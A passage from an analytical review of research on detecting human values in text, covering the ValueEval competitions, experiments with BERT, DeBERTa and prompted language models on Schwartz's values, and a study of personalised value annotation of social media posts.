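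For the same reason, the value frequencies don't show how cultures differ. The value of having a stable society applies to 42% of the African arguments and 23% of the American ones, but the African arguments come from recent editorials on a single platform, and editorials tend to cover topics like conflict and economic trouble.

### One argument, several possible motives

Even if annotators agreed perfectly and BERT reproduced all their labels, we still wouldn't know which values a speaker holds. This is an identification problem: the same observation fits several explanations. It follows from three premises:

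1. Several values can justify the same premise of an argument.
2. Annotators see only the text, and choose values that might be the speaker's justification.
3. Speakers may appeal to values that their audience holds, whether or not they share them.

A value label therefore records a plausible reading of the argument, not the speaker's motive. The first two premises are enough to show that the label may not match the reason the speaker had in mind. The third implies that even a correct account of the justification they would give in public may not reveal what they care about.

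Several values fit the argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. Proper behaviour and a safe country fit, and so do being just and having equality, because "anyone" suggests that the law should treat everybody alike.

Three people could make this argument for different reasons. A shopkeeper might be tired of burglaries and want a safer town. A judge might think exceptions would be unfair to people who have already gone to prison for the same crime. A politician might privately favour leniency but know that voters are worried about crime. Annotators would see the same words each time, so they would have no reason to change their labels. The label "Have a safe country" would match the shopkeeper's motive but not the judge's, and it would describe the voters' concerns better than the politician's own.

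The example of the politician is realistic. Kobbe and colleagues cite psychologists who recommend presenting political issues in terms of the other side's moral values. The crowdworkers who supplied most of the arguments in the dataset each wrote one for and one against the same position, so at least some of their arguments probably don't express their own priorities.

More annotators wouldn't solve the problem. If a thousand people read the argument about crime and all chose safety, we would know that safety is an obvious justification for it, but not whether the judge had safety in mind.

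The argument can still be evidence about the speaker. How strong it is depends on who tends to make such arguments:

odds of safety over fairness after hearing the argument = odds before × (probability that someone who cares mainly about safety would make it ÷ probability that someone who cares mainly about fairness would)

If the two kinds of people are equally likely to make the argument, hearing it doesn't change the odds. If people concerned with safety are 1.5 times as likely to make it, and the two motives are equally common, the probability that the speaker's motive is safety rises from 50% to 60%. The dataset can't supply these probabilities because it doesn't record what the writers cared about.

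Philosophers had met a similar problem with unstated premises. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, discusses Robert Ennis's distinction between the assumptions a person actually used in an argument and those the argument needs to be a good one. Ennis says that to identify a used assumption, we should look for the best explanation of the person's words, given what we know about the person and the situation. The annotators' question is about used assumptions, because it concerns the speaker's own justification. But the annotators knew almost nothing about the speaker, so in practice they had to judge which values would make the argument work, which is closer to identifying needed assumptions.

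Burke also points out that infinitely many additions would complete any incomplete argument. The one that assumes the least is always "if the premise is true, then so is the conclusion". It is at least as plausible as any other addition that would work, but it explains nothing. A fixed list of values rules it out, since annotators can only choose general goods such as a safe country. However, a value by itself doesn't complete the argument. To argue from the value of a safe country that everyone should be prosecuted, we also need the factual claim that prosecution makes a country safer.

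Most of the missing steps in everyday arguments may be factual claims of this kind. Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, asked three people to write the premises that would connect 500 pairs of claims. The researchers classified 50 of these premises, all about marijuana, and judged 85% to be about facts and 9% about values. So two people who both value safety can still disagree about prosecution because they disagree about whether it works.

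The same study shows how differently people fill a gap when they have no list to choose from. On average, the three annotators' premises had only 32% of their words in common. To connect a comment about marijuana-induced paranoia with the claim that legalisation causes crime, one annotator wrote six premises, including that paranoia causes war, while another wrote one. The low word overlap exaggerates the disagreement, since people can express the same premise in different words. But Boltužić and Šnajder accept that they can't recover the premises the original writers had in mind.

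More guidance doesn't remove such differences either. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) gave five annotators detailed guidelines based on common patterns of argument and asked them to find unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Alpha was 0.516 just for whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated part. One tweet expressed outrage that someone had been caught using false data to recommend vaccines for children. One annotator took the false data to be the reason for the outrage, another added an unstated premise about an agenda of control, and a third saw no argument with an unstated part. Pastor and Oostdijk note that attributing unstated assumptions to people risks attacking a straw man, and the writer of that tweet might well object to one of these readings.

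*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) treats such differences over the values behind arguments as natural, and warns that majority labels can hide them.

### When a plausible reading is enough

One can reply that the speaker's motive doesn't matter for analysing arguments. In Bench-Capon's framework, only the audience's ranking of values determines which arguments it accepts. If a town's residents care a great deal about safety, the argument for prosecuting every offender may persuade them, whether the shopkeeper, the judge or the politician makes it. The motive also doesn't matter when a researcher wants to find values that both sides of a debate appeal to, or when a search engine groups arguments by value. Kiesel and colleagues had uses like these in mind. I think the reply is right for such uses, because we learn something about an argument from a reading that many people find plausible,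 even if that reading is wrong about the speaker.

However, the label has to be plausible to the argument's audience. If an audience in Delhi doesn't associate an argument with the value that annotators in the US chose, the audience's ranking of that value won't predict its response. A list of plausible values also doesn't show which one matters most. Suppose an audience ranks safety first and equality last, and the argument about crime carries both labels. Whether the argument survives an attack based on mercy could depend on which of the two values the audience has in mind. Kiesel and colleagues suggest ranking the values behind each argument by importance as a next step.

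The reply also doesn't justify conclusions about the person who made the argument. Kiesel and colleagues list personality profiling as a possible application of their work, but that would require evidence that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Evidence that would narrow the candidates

Asking the speaker the annotators' question would give the most direct evidence. Follow-up questions can separate values that fit the original argument equally well. For example, we could ask whether people who felt forced to commit a crime should be prosecuted even if prosecution did nothing to prevent further crimes. Someone concerned only with safety should say no, while someone concerned with treating offenders equally could say yes. The speaker's other arguments would also help. If the speaker opposes harsh sentences whenever they fail to reduce crime, safety becomes a more likely motive than fairness.

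Chalaguine and colleagues did ask speakers about their values. Their chatbot asked women who got little exercise why they didn't do more, then asked them to choose the value they most associated with their reason. For instance, a woman who said she had to look after her children might choose family. In a second round, the chatbot collected reasons without asking for values, and other women chose among eight values for each reason. On average, 66% of these readers chose the most popular value for a given reason.

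This figure measures agreement among readers, since the women who gave the reasons in the second round never said which value they had in mind. The one comparison with speakers' own choices was indirect. A classifier trained on the values that women had chosen for their own reasons in the first round predicted the readers' most popular choice for 49% of the second-round reasons. Random guessing among the eight values would give 12.5%, but always guessing the most common value would do better, since some were much more common than others. The result suggests some connection between the values that speakers report and those that readers see. It would have been more informative to have readers label the first-round reasons and to count how often they chose the speaker's own value.

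What people do can also narrow down which values they might hold, especially when combined with what they say. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who installs solar panels, a choice that fits both sustainability and saving money. If the person explains the choice only in terms of cost, saving money becomes a more likely motive.

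They applied this idea to a survey in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies and could explain the choices in writing. Suppose a participant's points suggested that they valued nature more than cost, but their explanation for supporting a policy mentioned only cost. One of the methods then stopped counting their support for that policy as evidence that they cared about nature. Correcting such conflicts made the estimated rankings of values agree better with those of human evaluators.

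The researchers also proposed that a program should ask participants whether its estimates of their values were right, starting with those whose choices and explanations conflicted most. They tested this order using existing annotations in place of participants' answers, and it worked about as well as standard ways of choosing whom to ask. The human evaluators were also outside observers, so neither test compared the estimates with what the participants themselves said mattered most to them.

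## The ValueEval competitions: from short arguments to news in nine languages

In 2022, BERT was tested on a dataset of short arguments, where it had to identify the value categories behind each one. It did only slightly better than answering yes for every category. The team that built the dataset then enlarged it and ran two competitions, ValueEval'23 and ValueEval'24. The first used short arguments again, and the second used news articles and political manifestos.

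### Short arguments from six sources

The 2023 dataset has 9,324 arguments (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 4*). For each one, three crowdworkers again judged which of the 54 values might justify it. The organisers converted the answers into 20 value categories, which the teams' programs had to predict.

Most of the arguments (7,368) come from the same American collection as before. Another 1,098 come from an online platform where people discussed the future of the European Union, and 399 from the Indian group-discussion site that the organisers had used in 2022. These three sources make up the main dataset. The organisers used the other 459 arguments to test programs on unfamiliar material: 100 from the Chinese site Zhihu, 279 from the Nahj al-Balagha, a tenth-century Islamic religious text, and 80 from *New York Times* articles about the COVID-19 pandemic.

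As in 2022, the organisers put all arguments with the same conclusion into the same set, so that a program could not score well just by recognising which debate an argument came from. Each conclusion in the American data has about 104 arguments, so a random split would have put nearly every conclusion in both the training set and the test set.

The disadvantage is that 1,266 of the 1,576 test arguments concern just ten American conclusions, so small differences between teams mean little.

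### The winning ensemble

Thirty-nine teams took part, using ethicists' names as code names. "Adam Smith" won with an ensemble of 12 models. The team trained two versions each of DeBERTa and RoBERTa, one to minimise the penalty and the other to maximise F1. It trained each of these four versions on three different portions of the data to get the 12 models. The ensemble averaged the models' scores and applied one threshold to all categories.

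The table shows macro F1 for the winner, for a team from the company Hitachi, and for the organisers' two baselines.

| System | Main test set | Religious text | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Hitachi | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Yes to everything | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The organisers calculated macro F1 in an unusual way, by averaging precision and recall across categories and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. The usual method, averaging the F1 scores of the categories, would give about 0.54 for the winner, 0.39 for BERT and 0.25 for answering yes to everything, so the winner's lead hardly changes.

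The RoBERTa models had also trained on the whole collection that supplied the American arguments. The collection has no value labels, but it includes the text of most of the test arguments, which could have given these models an advantage they would not have on a new source. However, the ensemble's score rose slightly when the team later removed them and kept only the three DeBERTa models trained to maximise F1.

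Combining different teams' programs did not help either. On the main test set, at least one of the top five programs found 74% of the labels, but only 44% were found by all five. Despite these differences, no voting rule that Kiesel and colleagues tried beat the best single program. Requiring more votes raised precision but lowered recall by a similar amount.

### Religious and newspaper arguments

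The winner's drop in F1 from 0.56 on the main test set to 0.40 on the religious text probably overstates how much worse it became at recognising values. At least 88% of the main arguments have two or more value categories, compared with 33% of those from the religious text and 41% of those from the *New York Times*. Labels are therefore rarer in the unfamiliar sources, which lowers F1 even for a program that ignores the text. On the religious text, the winner scored about three times as high as a program that always answers yes, compared with about twice as high on the main test set.

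Hitachi beat the overall winner, Adam Smith, by 0.34 to 0.27 on the *New York Times* arguments, but its lead depends on a single category, interpersonal conformity, which covers politeness and respect for elders. Hitachi had a perfect F1 on it and Adam Smith had zero, and the teams' scores suggest that the category applies to only one or two of the 80 arguments. Without it, the two teams' F1 scores both average 0.27. The result is therefore weak evidence that the best program for one source may not be the best for another.

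Training on a few arguments from a new kind of source may help. The second-placed team's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.55 when it added the 100 arguments from Zhihu to its training data.

### Why nature was easy and humility hard

Scores differed much more between value categories than between the leading teams. In the table, the frequencies come from the scores of a baseline that always answers yes, and "best" is the highest F1 any team achieved on each category.

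| Value category | Approximate frequency | Yes to everything | BERT | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Security: personal | 34% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Universalism: objectivity | 30% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Face | 6% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Stimulation | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
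| Hedonism | 2% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Rarity explains only part of this. Nature is much less common than personal security but was easier to detect, and the best program did well on interpersonal conformity even though it is rarer than humility. A distinctive vocabulary probably helped, as with health in the 2022 data, since arguments about nature tend to mention pollution, animals or chemicals. Humility covers arguments against bragging, for accepting one's fate and for giving back to society, and these arguments have few words in common.

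The same F1 can also be a much larger improvement over always answering yes for one value than for another. A score of 0.39 is 13 times the always-yes score for hedonism but about three times the always-yes score for face.

Objectivity is the only category the organisers added to Schwartz's list. It covers arguments for rational thinking, seeking the truth and helping people make informed decisions. BERT and the best entries from 26 of the 39 teams did worse on it than the program that always answers yes. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that these low scores are linked to the theory. Schwartz and colleagues had left out truth-seeking because it correlated with values on all sides of the circle, so it has no clear place there.

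That may be part of the reason, but a correlation among people's questionnaire answers doesn't obviously make a value hard to recognise in text. The religious text also counts against this explanation, because BERT scored 0.35 on objectivity there and the always-yes program only 0.14. The cause may instead be the ten American debates that dominate the main test set. If objectivity was unusually common in one or two of them, programs trained on other debates would have missed many cases. Publishing the scores for each debate would show whether this happened.

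### Attained and constrained values in the news

The organisers of the 2024 competition changed both the texts and what annotators had to label (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of Touché 2024*). The dataset has 2,648 news articles and political manifestos from 2019 to 2023, with 74,231 sentences in nine languages. More than 70 value scholars marked passages and chose the values each passage refers to, rather than values that might justify an argument. Their list was Schwartz's 19 values, which do not include "objectivity".

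For each value, the annotators also recorded whether the text presents it as attained or constrained. A report that a new barrier has made a road safer presents security as attained, and a report that a flood has left a town without clean water presents it as constrained. Without this distinction, a newspaper that covers crime every day and one that covers falling crime could appear to treat security in the same way.

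Attainment is different from approval, however. For example, a sentence that reports a ban on a march presents freedom of action as constrained, even if the writer welcomes the ban.

### Why Hebrew sentences have so many labels

Each language had its own team to label the texts. The team's leader trained the annotators, discussed disagreements with them and decided the final labels. The table shows how many sentences received at least one value, and how much the annotators agreed before the leader resolved disagreements.

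| Language | Sentences with a value | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 86% | 0.56 |
| Bulgarian | 64% | 0.50 |
| Italian | 63% | 0.61 |
| Greek | 62% | 0.70 |
| German | 53% | 0.37 |
| Turkish | 47% | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 37% | 0.41 |
| English | 31% | 0.41 |
| French | 30% | 0.69 |

The teams labeled 86% of Hebrew sentences as having a value but only 30% of French ones, and either the texts or the teams could explain the difference. Hebrew news may cover more conflict, or the Hebrew sample may contain more manifestos, which probably refer to values more often than news reports do. The Hebrew team may also have counted weaker references. Nobody can use the published labels to tell these explanations apart, because each team read different texts.

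The Hebrew rate is higher than the French rate for 18 of the 19 values, all except hedonism. If the difference came only from the topics in the news, we would expect the French rate to be higher for more of the values. This suggests that the teams had different standards, although a larger share of manifestos could have a similar effect. But the gap varies widely between values. Power over others appears in 12.2% of Hebrew sentences and 2.4% of French ones, while nature appears in 2.2% and 2.0%. If the Hebrew team had only labelled more freely, it would probably have found more references to nature too, so both the texts and the teams probably contributed to the difference.

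The Greek team's alpha of 0.70 means that its annotators applied similar standards, but another team could agree just as well on different ones. Kiesel and colleagues monitored consistency across languages and discussed it with the team leaders every two weeks, but they report agreement only for each team and for the dataset as a whole.

A direct test would take fairly little work, since the dataset includes a machine translation of every text into English. The English team could label a few hundred translated Hebrew sentences, and the organisers could compare those labels with the Hebrew team's. Until someone does this, researchers should not use the label frequencies to conclude that the press in one country cares more about values than the press in another.

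### Results on the nine languages

Nine teams took part in 2024. The winner, "Hierocles of Alexandria", had a macro F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for BERT. The winner's score is lower than the 0.56 of 2023, but the values are much rarer in the 2024 data. Humility appears in only 0.2% of sentences, and even the most common value, societal security, appears in only 8.6%. Based on these frequencies, answering yes to everything would score about 0.06, compared with 0.26 in 2023.

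The winning program used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. To label a sentence, it used the text of that sentence and the two before it, plus markers for the values in those two. During training these markers came from the annotators, but during testing they came from the program's own predictions, so a mistake in one sentence could affect the next.

The two best teams used the original languages, while most of the others used the English translations. Kiesel and colleagues note that multilingual models did best, possibly because these models can tell from the language which annotators labelled a sentence. A model that recognises Hebrew can learn to assign values more readily to Hebrew sentences than to French ones. The winning team gave some of its models a separate final layer for each language. The same team reached 0.37 with English translations, so the advantage of using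 the original languages was small.

Without retraining, the ensemble that won in 2023 scored 0.20 on the new data, below a plain BERT model trained on the 2024 labels. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that programs for detecting values don't yet work reliably across genres. That seems right, but the genre was not the only change. The ensemble had learned from arguments that usually carry several value categories, and about half of the new sentences carry none, so its threshold for assigning a value was probably much too low. It had also been trained for a different task. Retuning the threshold on a few hundred news sentences would have shown how much of the loss was easy to fix.

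Deciding whether a value is attained or constrained was easier. The best programs had an F1 of 0.83, BERT had 0.81 and random guessing had 0.52. The programs were given the value each sentence referred to and only had to choose between the two options. In practice, a program would first have to find the value, and most of the errors occur at that step.

### Do value definitions help?

An ordinary classifier is trained without definitions of its labels, so adding them might help. The 2023 results don't show a clear benefit. According to Kiesel and colleagues, four teams added definitions of the values to their data and finished 7th, 14th, 19th and 23rd. But the teams also used different models and training methods, so their rankings can't isolate the effect of definitions.

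In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) ran a controlled test on the 2024 data. They wrote 58 short texts: 19 definitions of values, 25 guidelines for telling similar values apart, and 14 explanations of how values relate to one another. A program then added to each input the two texts whose embeddings were closest to the input's. This raised macro F1 by 0.013 to 0.030 for all five models tested, whether the models read only the sentence, a few sentences around it or the whole document.

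They then replaced the selected texts with two random ones from the same collection. The table shows the results for one version of DeBERTa and for the language model Gemma 3 12B, both of which read the whole document.

| Added text | DeBERTa | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.181 |
| Two random texts about values | 0.311 | 0.182 |
| Two selected texts about values | 0.314 | 0.202 |

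Gemma improved only when the texts were relevant to the sentence. Its prompt already contained a one-line definition of every value, so the selected texts probably helped by drawing attention to a few relevant distinctions. DeBERTa gained almost as much from random texts as from selected ones. Yeste and Rosso conclude that it learned what the labels mean by seeing the definitions repeatedly during training.

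DeBERTa may have improved only because random text made its training examples harder to memorise. A random definition of hedonism doesn't help a model decide whether a sentence on border controls refers to security. Since every text in the experiment was about values, the results can't show whether DeBERTa used their content. Adding random sentences about cooking or football would be a useful further control.

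Other choices can also change the score by at least as much as this gain. In this study, DeBERTa scored 0.260 when it was given only single sentences and one threshold was used for all values. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained the same version of DeBERTa on the same sentences but set a separate threshold for each value. It scored 0.293 without definitions, although other differences in training may have contributed.

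### Using Schwartz's hierarchy as a filter

Schwartz's theory also describes how the values relate to one another. Yeste and Rosso tested whether this information helps on the 2024 data by building their strict filter from his broad groups, and found no reliable improvement. For the values in each of eight broad groups, they compared the best filtered program with the best single unfiltered one. The unfiltered program scored higher in seven groups, by 0.004 to 0.018, and slightly lower in one. These differences are small, and they trained each model only once, so the results are better evidence that the filter doesn't help than that it does harm.

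If the filter wrongly excludes a broad group, the program can miss sentences it would otherwise have found. Suppose a program finds 40% of the sentences about tradition, and the filter recognises the right broad group in 80% of those. Together they find only 32%. To raise F1, the filter would have to improve precision enough to make up for the lower recall.

Yeste and Rosso also tried adding a first step that discards sentences that express no value. On the whole test set, macro F1 for one pair of broad groups was 0.58 with or without this step. On the validation set, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the higher score covered only the sentences that had passed the first step.

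Averaging a few models helped more than either filter. It raised macro F1 from 0.286 to 0.303 for the group of values that Schwartz associates with growth.

### Using the circle to choose labels

In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso used the circle as a mild preference instead of a strict filter. They placed the 19 values at equal distances around it and treated values up to two steps apart as neighbours and values at least eight steps apart as opposites. After DeBERTa had scored a sentence, their program compared possible sets of labels:

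score of a set = evidence for each label + bonus for each pair of neighbours − penalty for each pair of opposites

The evidence for a label depends on its probability *p* from DeBERTa and its threshold *t*:

evidence = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − log(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*))

It is positive when *p* is above the threshold, so without bonuses and penalties the program would choose the same labels as before.

Suppose the evidence is 0.30 for power over others and −0.05 for power over resources. Ordinary thresholds would assign only the first. If the bonus for neighbouring values is 0.10, the pair scores 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.35, which is higher than 0.30 for the first alone, so the program assigns both. In one test sentence, about allied countries maintaining sanctions, DeBERTa had chosen only power over others, while the correct label was power over resources. The program added the correct label but kept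 the wrong one.

Overall, macro F1 barely rose, from 0.2934 to 0.2943. The program changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. There was little room for improvement because rules about pairs of values matter mainly when a sentence has more than one value, and only 6% of the test sentences do.

Yeste and Rosso instead emphasise an error score that combines three measures of how a program's errors relate to the circle, such as how often a wrong label is opposite to every correct one. The program lowered this score from 0.563 to 0.548. The score stayed at about 0.563 when the values were in a random order around the circle, or when distances were based on how often values appear together. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the true order matters.

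This conclusion is too strong. The penalty is based on Schwartz's circle, so a program that follows the same circle has an obvious advantage over one that follows a random order. The comparison confirms only that the program works as designed. If the theory helped to detect values, the true order would bring the labels closer to the annotators' labels than a random order does. But macro F1 was 0.2943 for the true order and 0.2935 for the random one, and the difference was not significant in any of five training runs.

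Building the circle into DeBERTa's training had a similar result. A penalty for assigning probability to distant values gave a macro F1 of 0.2958, compared with 0.2949 for a penalty based on a random order.

Language models do seem to confuse values that are neighbours on the circle. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked language models to choose which of Schwartz's ten original values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. In the 20 test runs they analysed, the models chose correctly 68% of the time. In 51% of their errors, the models chose a neighbour of the correct value, compared with 24% expected from how often each model used each label. The most lopsided confusion was between universalism, which concerns the welfare of everyone, and benevolence, which concerns people close to us. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism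 texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.

The texts were easier than most, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those on which two other AI models had agreed. Both human annotators chose the same value as those models for 61% of the texts, and the main confusions were the same in this subset.

This may explain why the circle has helped classifiers so little. We can predict from it that a program is likely to confuse neighbours such as universalism and benevolence, but not which one a sentence refers to. A bonus for neighbours makes the program more likely to assign both, although annotators usually chose at most one.

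### Language models on the 2024 data

In published results on the 2024 data, prompted language models score well below the best trained classifiers. The table shows each model's highest score, all on the same test set.

| System | Trained on the 2024 labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of ValueEval'24 | Yes | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa with whole documents and texts about values | Yes | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.25 |
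| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) | No | 0.24 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 0.22 |
| Winner of ValueEval'23 | No | 0.20 |

One team in the 2024 competition gave GPT-4o the annotators' descriptions of the values and asked it for at most one value per sentence. The team's F1 for humility was 0.15, while the winner's was zero. Humility hardly ever occurs, so a model that needs no training examples has an advantage in detecting it.

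The other language-model results come from the two studies by Yeste and Rosso. Giving the models the whole document instead of one sentence raised DeBERTa's macro F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 but lowered Qwen's from 0.215 to 0.171. DeBERTa could learn from its training examples how to use the surrounding text, while Qwen may have labelled values that appeared elsewhere in the document.

These scores also depend on the prompt. Qwen scored 0.215 on single sentences in one study and 0.243 in the other, although both prompts defined all 19 values. This difference is about as large as the gain from adding selected texts about values. When Yeste and Rosso described Schwartz's circle in the prompt, Qwen's macro F1 fell slightly, to 0.240, and its average number of labels per sentence rose from 1.07 to 1.50. The annotators had assigned an average of 0.58.

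All four language models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models would probably score higher, especially with labelled examples in the prompt, which neither study included. But as with moral foundations, a trained classifier can learn the annotators' habits, which a short prompt doesn't convey. This matters even more here if the Hebrew team labelled weaker references to values than the French team did.

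## Whose reading counts: 1,079 people label the values in social media posts

A classifier trained on the ValueEval data learns a single reading of each text, although readers often disagree. Epstein and colleagues measured how much people disagree about which values social media posts express and built a model that predicts which values a particular person would see in a post.

### From 281 feeds to 5,211 posts

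In May 2024, Epstein and colleagues paid 281 Americans who use X (formerly Twitter) to install a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds. The extension collected 265,442 posts, both from accounts the users followed and from X's algorithmic feed. After removing duplicates, non-English posts, and posts that were private, deleted or missing their context, the researchers had 142,652 left.

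The researchers then used GPT-4o to choose among these posts. It rejected 37% as hard to understand and another 1,937 as unsuitable to show annotators. It rated the remaining 87,446 from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. For each user and each value, the researchers drew a post from that user's feed that GPT-4o had rated at least 4 for the value, because a random sample would have contained very few posts about the rarer values.

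Another 1,079 people rated 30 posts each, which gave 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post. Each annotation consists of 19 ratings, but few people would answer 19 questions about every post, so the researchers arranged the questions as a tree based on Schwartz's theory. Readers first judged whether a post expressed outcomes for oneself or for others, then moved on to broad groups such as conservation, and rated individual values only within the groups they had marked as present.

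Before starting, participants practised on four invented posts and then took a test on four more. They needed only two correct answers to continue. If these were yes-or-no judgments, someone guessing at random would pass 69% of the time, so the test can't have screened out many people who misunderstood the values.

### How far readers agreed

The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two readers rank the 19 values for a post. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average for two readers of the same post was 0.201.

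Readers agree more than this low figure suggests. If one reader sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree that the other 17 values are absent, but their correlation is −0.06. If neither reader sees any value, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers leave the pair out. The researchers therefore recommend using the correlations only to compare methods.

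In some disagreements, both readings are clearly reasonable. One post reported that a large solar storm was about to reach Earth. One participant praised the post for giving people useful information, which the researchers link to caring or universal concern. Another thought of the northern lights and the beauty of the Earth, which the researchers link to humility and nature. In a post about a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one participant focused on gratitude to those who inspire us, and another on the player's success.

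The post on invisible disabilities, in which everyone saw universal concern but only some saw humility, is a harder case. Epstein and colleagues consider both readings valid because the post can remind people to be humble about the conclusions they draw about others. However, they follow Schwartz in defining humility as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. Being careful about judging strangers is humility in the everyday sense but fits this definition poorly. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the label means, and better instructions could reduce it.

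### Twenty-five questions for each reader

The personalised model has two parts. The first is a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned to predict readers' average ratings, using 600 posts on which people had agreed relatively well.

The second part adjusts these predictions to the individual. Every participant answered 25 calibration questions about a fixed set of posts, such as how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism. To find questions that divide people, the researchers had earlier asked 51 others to rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how people's answers differ, and chose the post and value that best represented each of the 25 largest patterns.

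For each value, they then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here, 500). It predicts a person's rating of a post from that person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post.

The researchers tested everything on 1,496 posts they had kept out of training. The table shows how well different predictions matched an individual's ratings.

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
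|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
| One other reader | 0.201 |
| The other readers' average, rounded | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model's correlation (0.334) is 66% higher than another reader's (0.201) and 28% higher than the consensus's (0.260).

### How much of the gain is personal?

The fine-tuned GPT-4o, which makes the same prediction for everyone, accounts for most of the 66% improvement over another reader (0.093 of 0.133, or 70%), so most of the improvement came without personalisation. Adding the calibration answers and the random forests raised the correlation by a further 14%.

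A model can easily agree with people more than they agree with one another, because averaging removes individual quirks. If every pair of readers has the same correlation *r*, the average of *k* readers should have this correlation with one more reader:

expected correlation = √*k* × *r* ÷ √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.201, the formula gives 0.33 for five readers and approaches 0.45 as the number of readers grows. It is meant for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations with many tied ratings. Still, it shows that a score of 0.334 doesn't require any knowledge of the individual.

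The actual consensus scored only 0.260, and rounding may be one reason. If four people rate a value 0 and the fifth rates it 2, the average of 0.4 rounds to 0, the same as a value nobody saw. A random forest's predictions are averages that need not be whole numbers, so it can rank such a value above one that is absent.

It is also unclear how much the calibration answers contributed to the last 14%. The random forests learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and the extra ratings could have helped correct mistakes that GPT-4o makes for everyone. Training the same forests without the calibration answers would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

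The results for humility are another reason for doubt. Personalisation changed the predictions for humility more than for any other value, by 0.77 points on average, although none of the 25 questions is about humility. The model must have relied on answers about other values, perhaps because people who rate one value highly tend to rate others highly too. That would improve its predictions without showing that it had learned how a person understands humility.

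Finally, the researchers split the data by post, not by person. On average, more than half of each participant's ratings were in the training data, and 25 answers on a seven-point scale are probably enough to identify almost anyone, so the forests may have learned the habits of particular participants. A short questionnaire is meant to make the model useful for new people, and testing that would require keeping some participants out of training altogether.

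### Effects of the selection and the tree

Selecting posts with GPT-4o probably made the unadapted GPT-4o look worse than it is. A post could be chosen only if GPT-4o had rated it high, so posts that it wrongly rated high are overrepresented. For example, people gave an average dominance rating of 0.47 to posts that GPT-4o had rated at least 4 for dominance, and 0.37 to the other posts. For humility the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that could be due to chance. The selection worked much better for nature, where the averages were 3.08 and 0.47. So the 0.165 doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with people less than they agree with one another on ordinary posts.

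The filter for comprehensibility, by contrast, may have raised agreement among people, because it tended to remove posts that need context, which readers would probably interpret in more varied ways. Agreement on an unfiltered feed could therefore be lower than 0.201. The filter was also unreliable: three of the researchers checked 200 posts, and their results imply that more than a third of the posts it had rejected were understandable. Because the posts were selected, they don't show how often people encounter each value on X.

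The tree also makes a rating of zero ambiguous. The reader may have considered the value and found it absent, or may have rejected the broad group it belongs to and never been asked about it. As with Yeste and Rosso's strict filter, one early decision can set several ratings to zero and make two readers seem to disagree more than they do. It can also make them seem to agree more than they do, if both reject a group containing a value they would have noticed if asked.

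Epstein and colleagues have the data for a partial test of the tree's effect, though they didn't run one. The 51 people in the earlier study rated values through the tree, while the 1,079 participants answered the 25 calibration questions directly. Comparing the two groups' ratings of the same posts and values would show whether the tree produces more zeros.

### Is disagreement error or information?

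Perspectivism is the practice of treating disagreement among annotators as information about the readers. Researchers have traditionally treated it as error and tried to average it away. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes two forms of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers may give some annotators more weight than others but still produce one label. In the strong form, they keep the full range of answers and take account of who gave them.

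The best argument for averaging is that people also disagree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. When someone changes their answer on a second reading, at least one of the two answers doesn't reflect a stable perspective. To the extent that these inconsistencies are random, averaging cancels them out and leaves what readers have in common. The fine-tuned GPT-4o results support this, because the model was trained to predict the average and matched individuals better than other individuals did.

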